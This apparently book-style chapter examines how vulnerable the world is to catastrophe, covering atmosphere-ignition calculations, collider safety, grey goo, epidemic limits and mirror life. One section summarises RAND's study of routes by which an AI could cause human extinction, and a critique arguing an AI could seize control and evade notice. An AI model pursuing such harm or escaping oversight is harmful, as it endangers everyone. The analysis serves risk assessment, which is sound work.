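According to Nielsen, most people assume a friendly world without arguing for it. That assumption made sense when even medium-sized destruction was difficult. To show how it could fail, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating. Ordinary fires cannot burn there, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand, and burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen,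 so the fire would spread across the land. The inhabitants would find this idea absurd until they learned enough chemistry, and then any of them could start the fire. Nielsen has made only basic checks on the chemistry, so the example is only an illustration. It does show that a civilisation may have a long safe history only because nobody has yet learned how to cause a catastrophe.

People's intuitions about such cases are not worth much. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, and he insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. "I speak as an expert in explosives", he said. Nielsen thinks belief in the hypothesis still depends heavily on a person's training. Physicists and biologists, unlike economists, have often seen simple rules produce shocking effects. He doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis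 in the usual way. A cheap invention that killed everyone would refute the friendly world hypothesis, but nobody would be left to discuss the result, and it would not prove that the disaster had been near-inevitable.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) asks how vulnerable the world is, having come to think that the hypothesis should not be treated as simply true or false. He treats the answer as a position on a spectrum that shifts with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, though keeping up the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he writes, bioengineering has put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. He offers no data series for this last step, so Hanson's complaint still applies.

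The question is better because it allows partial answers. A pathogen is less dangerous when more people are already immune, and fire became less dangerous to cities when people adopted building codes and fire brigades. Nielsen also denies that every possible technology is bound to arrive. There are far too many to explore them all, so most will never exist, and institutions influence which ones people find. This leaves people more choice than the urn metaphor implies.

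Superintelligent AI may leave less time to find defences. Nielsen fears that it could uncover unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster than humans have, while many defences would still depend on institutions that change slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that an explosion of new technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, although technology can also protect people. Under Bostrom's hypothesis, faster invention shortens the time people have to find a defence between draws from the urn, though it does not change what the urn contains.

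Nielsen does not say how to measure the world's vulnerability. For weapons that individuals could use, N, q and s are a reasonable start, and each can change separately: a simpler laboratory method raises N, and a good vaccine lowers s. No similar measure works for a hidden accident, because nobody is willing to cause one and the risk depends on whether the accident is physically possible.

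## Physical laws as a limit on accidental destruction

If a process is physically impossible, no police or treaty is needed to prevent it. This may be the only restraint that works against the accidents Bostrom calls Type-0, because the people running the experiment see no reason to stop. But somebody has to work out in advance what is impossible. Physicists have tried to do this for atomic bombs and particle colliders. Both times they had to rely on argument, because a direct test would have meant running the experiment they were worried about.

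### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make hydrogen in the air and water fuse into helium, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). The heat from this fusion would cause more fusion, until the reaction had consumed the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the bomb project, as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

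The best-known argument that a nuclear explosion cannot ignite the atmosphere is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in August 1946. Because they wrote it a year after the first explosions, it may not be exactly the reasoning that reassured physicists before the first test. They concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, because they considered it the part most likely to react. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen nuclei release energy, which heats the surrounding particles, with how fast hot electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it.

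When they were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value, assuming, for instance, that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched. Even so, the losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains", according to the report as quoted by Inside Science. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and above a hundred billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would have to be about a hundred metres across, or the fast particles would escape before they could cause more reactions. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas a bomb needs several kilograms. The electrons in a region that large would also lose energy to light passing through, which would stop the reaction.

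The authors still mentioned a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself, and wanted more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such burning under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

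The answer was reassuring, but the best version of it came more than thirty years after the first nuclear test in July 1945. Teller wrote that October that the risk had been greater at that test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. People have to decide whether to run a new kind of experiment when they know least about it.

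### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, or 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but got 15. They had assumed that only one of the fuel's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would react. Lithium-7 reacted as well and contributed most of the explosion's energy, according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

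Some of the world's best nuclear physicists made this error, even though they knew that a mistake could kill people. They understood the underlying theory, but their model of the bomb left out an important reaction.

The ignition calculation was not necessarily as fragile, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit on the energy released, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo wanted a best estimate of the yield. They assumed that nitrogen reacted at practically every opportunity, so they could not have underestimated it as the designers underestimated lithium-7. Their limit could fail only if they had left out some process altogether, which is what they meant by a less simple mode of burning. Castle Bravo shows that experts do sometimes leave out a process. Its yield was about 2.5 times the prediction, a bigger error than the margin of 1.6 in the hottest air would have allowed,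 although the calculation of that margin already exaggerated the dangers.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

Particle colliders raise a similar fear with much less familiar physics. Ord and colleagues list three ways in which people have imagined a collider destroying the Earth:

- Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent collision might tip a small region into a lower state, and the resulting bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
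- A collision might make a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing strange quarks, which would convert the atomic nuclei it met into more strange matter.
- A collision might make a microscopic black hole that stayed in the Earth and swallowed it.

Nobody understands strange matter well enough to repeat the kind of calculation that worked for nitrogen. Physicists have relied instead on evidence from natural collisions like those in particle colliders. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth since it formed. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at an energy of about 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV). According to CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth in collisions of at least that energy. That is equivalent to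 about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The equivalent figure is about a billion for the Sun and about 10³¹ for the stars of the visible universe.

This argument is appealing because it needs no theory of strangelets or of the vacuum. If a collision of a certain energy could destroy a planet, some planets should already have been destroyed. But the argument had two gaps that physicists had to fill.

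One difference between cosmic-ray and collider collisions is the speed of the particles they produce. A cosmic ray hits an atom that is nearly at rest, and whatever it produces flies onward at close to the speed of light, so a heavy new particle that was harmful might pass straight through the Earth and do nothing. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the same particle could come out moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

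The other gap is a selection effect. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), describes an imagined universe in which the average region loses all its life every 10,000 years. Very few planets would escape for billions of years by luck, and any observers would live on those planets. They would look back on a long and peaceful history, as people on Earth do. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence by itself that such catastrophes are rare, because nobody could have observed the alternative.

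### Evidence from places where nobody lives

The way to avoid the selection effect is to look at things whose destruction would have left people on Earth alive to notice. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom also cite the planets seen crossing in front of other stars, and the many stars more than 10 billion years old.

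This doesn't work for a bubble of new vacuum. It would arrive at the same moment as the light from whatever it had destroyed, so nobody could see a neighbour's destruction and survive. For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the fact that the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is rather late for a habitable planet. If bubbles destroy any given region about once every τ years on average, the chance that a region is still intact at time t is exp(−t/τ). When τ is short, nearly all observers should be on planets that formed early. They multiplied exp(−t/τ) by an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date, and concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

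They then used this to set an upper limit on the risk from colliders. An earlier safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York, had suggested that natural events would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as the machine would. If nature causes fewer than one per billion years, colliders cause fewer than one per trillion years, a yearly risk below 10⁻¹².

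Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found a basic error in the first version of this argument. An asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. If the rate of destruction is constant, a planet that formed early is no more likely to last long enough for observers to evolve than one that formed late, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's late formation. The argument works only for catastrophes that can also ruin a region before any planet has formed there, such as a bubble of new vacuum. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent in the revised version of their paper, which relies on the formation date only for such catastrophes.

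Kent also disputed the final number. On the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, the collider risk is ten times lower than the natural rate, not a thousand times, which would raise the limit from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰. He also disagreed with Tegmark and Bostrom that 10⁻¹² is "reassuringly small". It amounts to less than one expected death per century among people now alive, but in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent calculates that to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards, the yearly risk would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵, even if future generations are given no weight.

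The gap about speed mattered most for black holes. Nearly all physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate at once by Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, considered what would happen if it did not. A stable black hole with an electric charge would be no threat, because the Earth stops charged particles, so those made by cosmic rays would have accumulated here long ago, and the Earth has survived. A dangerous black hole would have to be both stable and neutral, which is an odd combination because the effect that lets a black hole shed its charge depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. If those principles fail, the black hole probably keeps its charge, and the Earth's survival is again evidence that it would be harmless.

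Giddings and Mangano assumed the odd combination anyway. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes inside white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral ones. Those black holes would have consumed the stars in much less than a billion years, but astronomers know of white dwarfs older than that. Neutron stars provided an additional check. The two ranges overlap and together cover every possible distance. To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. For the theories with the smallest extra dimensions, consuming the Earth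 would take around 100 billion years.

The evidence from white dwarfs closes the gap about speed. It also avoids the selection effect, because we could observe a white dwarf collapse many light years away without being harmed. According to *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024), searches at the LHC have found no microscopic black holes. This is better evidence than the Earth's survival alone, because people would still have been alive to record any black holes that evaporated harmlessly.

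A more powerful collider needs a new analysis. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) provides one for a proposed 100 TeV collider, again using white dwarfs and neutron stars. According to *Cosmic Colliders in Binary Blazars Probing Ultra-High-Energy Particle Physics* (Galanti, 2026), cosmic rays striking matter at rest reach collision energies of roughly 100 TeV, so the proposed collider would be near the top of the range for which this natural record exists. Galanti argues that jets from pairs of giant black holes produce collisions at higher energies. If so, the natural record extends beyond that range, but in places much harder to study than the Moon.

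### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that no physicist has published a probability for a black hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano once spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number is hard to interpret, because a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the calculation is right, and people make mistakes more often than once in 10⁴⁰ calculations.

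Ord and colleagues made this precise. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a trillion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is one in a million. The possibility that the report is sound contributes about 10⁻¹² to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁹. The total is about one in a billion, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of 10⁻¹², the total would be almost the same.

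One in a thousand is a reasonable, perhaps low, estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can kill. Physics may do better than medicine, but one influential analysis of the risk from strangelets at RHIC contained a flaw. It used a chain of about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. The analysis ignored the selection effect, and the collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out.

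A second, independent argument can reduce this kind of doubt, though more arithmetic can't remove it. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This is why Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano, whose argument about white dwarfs is needed only if the ones about evaporation and charge fail. Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC's safety case should not be the final word.

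The weakest part of their case is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, for which they admit there is hardly any evidence. The example above put this risk at one in a million. If it were one in a trillion, the possibility of a flaw would add almost nothing to the total. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall, and nobody has found any danger that the mistake at RHIC concealed. So although the formula is a good reason to distrust a claim of 10⁻⁴⁰, it is a poor reason to believe that the true risk is as high as one in a billion.

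Ord and colleagues also considered whether their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They replied that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. That seems right for pencils, but colliders are different because physicists have described specific, though speculative, mechanisms for disaster that switching the machine off would avoid.

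### Natural extinction and directed search

People sometimes argue more broadly that humans have survived for a very long time on a planet with asteroids, volcanoes and plagues, so perhaps the species is hard to wipe out. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. If the yearly chance of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is exp(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. With a yearly risk of one in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the natural risk is probably below that too, though this is less certain. The genus *Homo* has existed for about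 2 million years, which by the same looser standard gives a yearly limit of one in 870,000.

The selection effect also weakens this argument, but less than one might expect. If extinction were very common, the few species that survived long enough to study their own past would mostly have developed science unusually fast, and so would have short histories. A long history is therefore still evidence of safety. In the paper's simplest model, even an extreme selection effect raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The effect would invalidate the argument only if it were nearly impossible for observers to appear early. The authors think this is implausible, since some groups in Africa had art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. The limits also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals, whose survival was not necessary for human observers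 to exist.

These results cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they exclude nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take President Kennedy's guess that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis were at least one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. The extinction risk in that year would then have been more than four times even their loosest limit.

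We can infer little about new technology from the record, because natural processes try combinations at random, while designers can use their understanding to choose which ones to try. Nielsen's point about chemistry applies to biology too. A DNA sequence of only 100 letters has about 10⁶⁰ possible forms, more than there are atoms in the Earth, so random processes have produced almost none of them.

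The laws of physics can allow an event that has no known natural precedent. Uranium lay in the Earth's crust for more than four billion years, and no natural process is known to have made it explode like a bomb. Such an explosion was physically possible, but it requires concentrated fissile material brought together very quickly, and natural processes don't tend to arrange it that way. In 1938, someone would have been wrong to conclude from this long record that a nuclear explosion was impossible on Earth. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission that December, and physicists tested a bomb less than seven years later.

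The cosmic-ray argument is much better, because similar particles have collided in nature countless times at the energies a collider reaches. Even so, the products of collider and cosmic-ray collisions move at different speeds, and addressing that difference required a long paper about white dwarfs. A new organism or machine may have no natural counterpart, in which case there is no natural record to examine.

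Understanding helps people avoid accidents because, unlike natural processes, they can predict the consequences of what they do. Teller's colleagues, for example, calculated beforehand whether the air would burn. This is an advantage as long as the designers want to avoid a catastrophe, but somebody who wants to cause one can use the same calculation to work out what it would require.

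## Material and biological limits on self-spreading technologies

A machine or organism that copies itself needs materials and energy, and it gives off heat. A disease also needs hosts. Some of these limits only slow the copying, and a design different enough from ordinary life could avoid others.

### Machines that eat the biosphere

Weeks after Joy's essay appeared, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) tried to quantify the "gray goo" scenario in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He imagined a microscopic robot that could digest any living thing and turn its carbon into more robots. He estimated that the simplest version would contain about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself, whereas the fastest bacteria take at least 15 minutes. If nothing slowed it down, a single robot and its descendants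 would use up the carbon in all living things in a little over two hours.

Self-copying robots drifting on the wind would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, although releases in many places would shorten this. They could not copy themselves from rock, which contains very little usable energy or carbon. The designs of the time also needed sulphur, which is so scarce in living tissue that the robots might take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves. Engineers could probably design around some of these shortages.

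Freitas thought waste heat was a tighter limit. He expected that building a kilogram of robots by any foreseeable method would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. So the surface warms until

sunlight absorbed + waste heat = εσAT⁴,

where A is the Earth's surface area, T its temperature in kelvin, σ a physical constant and ε a number close to 1 for a dark surface. About 10¹⁶ watts of waste heat would warm the planet by 4°C, which Freitas took to be roughly the point at which climate scientists would notice at once. He calculated that robots which stayed within that limit would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster robots would run hotter and be easier to detect. If they worked fast enough to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, the last round of copying would still take about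 12 days, and any more heat would start to boil their food.

In a mailing-list reply, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) had several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly been about generalities. Those numbers can be checked, and the 20-month estimate looks too long. It assumes that the last round of copying alone releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, but elsewhere in the paper Freitas puts the chemical energy of the entire biosphere at about 10²³ joules. Robots that lived on biomass could not release more heat than it contains. At 10¹⁶ watts, 10²³ joules would last about four months.

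The estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram matters even more. Drexler had calculated that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory waste only a thousandth as much energy. The last round could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling any water. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and plants, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. So the heat limit probably applies to early machines, but it comes from inefficient engineering, and the laws of physics would allow a much faster machine.

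Even under a strict heat limit, the robots would eventually consume the whole biosphere. Freitas was counting on people to notice the heat and destroy the robots. He recommended continuous infrared surveillance from satellites, research on defences and an immediate moratorium on building free-foraging artificial replicators. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, his later book with Merkle, he still expected countermeasures to be feasible but to take "significant effort to develop and deploy".

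Some of Freitas's other scenarios would leave much less time. In one, airborne robots feed on carbon dioxide and sunlight. Their growth would slow once they began to shade one another, but by then they would have darkened the sky, going from blocking 1 per cent of sunlight to nearly all of it in about three and a half hours. Freitas hoped that sensitive dust monitors would find them much earlier. He was more worried about robots that multiplied quietly and then switched to destroying things, because destroying things takes much less material than converting them. Devastation in Bostrom's sense would also be easier than consuming the biosphere. Robots that ate only the main grain crops could starve billions of people while producing a small fraction of the heat.

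Drexler warned about runaway replicators in 1986 but later came to think that industry had no use for them. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarised a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix, which argued that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things molecule by molecule. Drexler still thought runaway replicators were possible in principle, but a machine that can forage in the wild is hard to design, and a manufacturer gains nothing from that ability. Brown and Duguid had expected early replicators to survive only under careful control, and on Drexler's view commercial engineers would have no reason to make hardier ones. Freitas agreed that a replicator able to forage in the wild would take a long, deliberate effort to build and was very unlikely to arise by accident. This is a good answer to Joy's fear of a laboratory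 accident. It is less reassuring about people who want a weapon, although they would face the same long effort.

### What usually stops a disease

Living replicators already exist. If a bacterium and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This hasn't happened in the more than three billion years that bacteria have existed, because they run out of food and other organisms eat or poison them.

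A disease can also run out of hosts. R₀ is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. As people die or recover with immunity, fewer can still catch the disease, and the epidemic shrinks once their share of the population falls below 1/R₀. In the simplest textbook model, where everybody mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies z = 1 − exp(−R₀z).

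| R₀ | Share who eventually catch the disease | People out of 8 billion who never do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 480 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 56 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 360,000 |
| 15 | 99.99997% | 2,400 |

The R₀ in the last row is in the range usually given for measles. If a disease that contagious killed everyone it infected and stopped only when it ran out of hosts, very few people in this model would survive. More would survive in reality, because people live in separate places and would hide. But far fewer deaths would meet Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for devastation. A disease with an R₀ of 2 that killed one in five of the people it infected would kill about 16 per cent of humanity.

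A disease that kills its hosts sooner gives them less time to infect others, which is why people often say that a very deadly disease cannot spread far. If an infected person infects others at a rate β, recovers at a rate γ and dies of the disease at a rate α, then R₀ = β/(γ + α), so a higher death rate by itself reduces spread. But a germ that multiplies faster inside its host may become both more contagious and more deadly, and natural selection may then favour intermediate levels of both.

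The classic evidence comes from Australia, which released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of infected rabbits. Within a few years slower-killing strains had become the most common, which fits the theory, but most of them still killed between 70 and 95 per cent. Deadlier strains later reappeared as the rabbits evolved resistance.

Biologists dispute how widely the trade-off applies, because death reduces spread only if it comes before the host has infected others. Untreated HIV kills almost everyone it infects, but usually after about ten years. Cholera can spread through water, so patients who are too sick to move can still infect people. The trade-off is also a tendency that takes many generations of evolution to appear, so it provides little protection against the first wave of a new disease.

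Differences in immunity are a better reason to expect survivors. About 1 per cent of people of northern European descent inherit two copies of a gene variant that protects them against most strains of HIV, and they had it before the virus reached them. Among eight billion people, some could probably survive any given natural disease.

Isolation can also protect people, as it did during the 1918 influenza pandemic. Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its population, while American Samoa kept a strict quarantine and had no deaths. But remote communities often have little immunity to a disease that does arrive. In Okak, a settlement in Labrador, the same influenza killed 204 of 263 people.

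Diseases sometimes drive animals extinct. In 2006 Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty found that infectious disease had contributed to fewer than 4 per cent of the 833 recorded extinctions of plants and animals since 1500, usually along with other causes. In one of the clearest cases, two rat species native to Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, disappeared within about a decade of black rats arriving with a blood parasite. The worst case is the chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of amphibians. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues attributed declines in 501 species to it and presumed 90 of them extinct.

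Host depletion did not save these animals, because the diseases could survive outside the vulnerable species. The black rats tolerated the parasite and went on spreading it. Some frogs carry chytrid without getting very ill, and the fungus can survive for a while in water. A disease that lives in only one species tends to die out as its hosts become scarce, but one with other hosts can keep infecting a vulnerable species until none are left. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than the rats of one island, so these extinctions are weak evidence of how likely ours is, but they do show that a disease is much more dangerous when it has another host or can survive in the environment.

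### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Unlike an ordinary disease, an intelligent attacker might seek out survivors. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead researcher, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by looking for one. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

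They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or irradiate all usable farmland. Even if an AI detonated them over the places with the most flammable material, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The result would be "cataclysmic", but some people would survive and might rebuild.

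The team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. Reaching communities that had cut themselves off would be harder for the attacker. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely route to extinction but did not rule them out.

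The third route was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The report called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the team's hypothesis, although the team could not see exactly how AI would be instrumental. Physics would permit it, so the main obstacle is social, because an attacker would have to hide the purpose of an enormous chemical industry.

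In all three cases, the AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people's help or escape their notice, and keep working after the people who maintain its power stations and computers had died. The team concluded that none of this could happen by accident, although Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. The routes could also be combined. A pathogen would not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors lived, and a small remnant might not survive the next natural disaster.

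The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had made the attacker's task too hard. It argued that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then take as long as it needed to kill the rest, by any method. A commenter replied that this changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study ways of killing everyone.

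The commenter is right about the scope of RAND's study, but the objection still matters, because permanent AI rule over a surviving population would also be an existential catastrophe. Isolated survivors are also much less of a safeguard if the attacker has centuries to find them. However, the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country. An AI would need an equivalent, so it would still have to control physical systems and either keep people working for it or manage without them.

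RAND's results offer no reassurance about devastation, because its nuclear scenario falls short of extinction but would almost certainly pass Bostrom's lower threshold for devastation.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. It would work as well on its own as its natural counterpart, but many interactions between organisms depend on molecules fitting together by shape, and a mirror-image molecule doesn't fit where the original does.

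In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should create mirror organisms. They wrote that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spread through many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates, according to Think Global Health, and some had spent years working toward the technology. Most of the 38 had at first doubted that it could be a major risk.

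They expect natural checks on mirror bacteria to fail. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune cells normally display, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it did not, even a bacterium with no special ability to cause disease might multiply until it killed its host. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

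Such an organism would also avoid most of the limits on ordinary disease. It could live in soil, water and many different hosts, so it would not die out when one species became scarce. Killing a host quickly would do little to limit its spread if it did not need that host. Differences between people's immune systems would give less protection, because everybody's proteins have the same handedness. An isolated community would be safe only until an animal or the weather brought the bacteria in.

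Food is the most obvious remaining limit. Many nutrients have a handedness, and a mirror bacterium could not use most of them as easily as its competitors. But some common bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow well on nutrients without handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments, including the bodies of potential hosts, contain enough of these. They acknowledge that poorer access to food would be a disadvantage, but argue that freedom from predators might outweigh it.

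Some evidence also suggests that the immune system would retain some ability to fight mirror bacteria. In 1990 David Wade and colleagues made mirror versions of several small proteins that animals use to kill bacteria by puncturing their outer membranes. The mirror versions killed ordinary bacteria about as well as the natural ones did. By symmetry, the natural ones should be able to kill mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues say that many defences would be weakened, but not that every defence would fail. Nobody knows whether the remaining defences would be enough, and a direct test would require creating the mirror bacteria people fear, a problem that also arose with the bomb and the colliders.

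The danger is therefore plausible but unproven. Evolution could never have produced a mirror organism by small steps, because it would have had to reverse all of these molecules at once. So the long history of life on Earth is no evidence that mirror life would be harmless.

Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but Adamala and colleagues do not consider this safe enough. The bacterium might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and other people could remove the safeguard or build a version without it. They also doubt that mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect more than a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

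They recommended forbidding research that aims to create mirror bacteria, unless compelling evidence emerges that the bacteria would be safe. They would also forbid some earlier steps, such as making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would not restrict most research on synthetic cells, or work on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

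Since then, little of the public argument has favoured building a mirror organism. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title. Glass signed the 2024 warning, so he is not a neutral judge of how widely others share this opinion. Ireland also reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think, and that scientists still have to decide where research should stop. This is difficult because useful and dangerous work begin with the same chemistry.

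Calls for a halt continued through 2026. In June, *Tι είναι ο «Οργανισμός της Αποκάλυψης» που τρομάζει τους επιστήμονες* (Tsavalos, 2026) reported an international appeal by scientists to suspend the development of mirror life, and *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described scientists pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that it may now be possible to detect mirror life, which would help people respond to a release but would not stop the organism growing. That month, RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) to introduce officials to an emerging policy discussion.

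According to Glickstein's guide, scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Until then, the main protection is that nobody can make it. Adamala and colleagues want to preserve that protection for as long as possible by ensuring that anyone who tries to create mirror life would still face several difficult, expensive and slow steps.

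## How many people would and could cause a catastrophe

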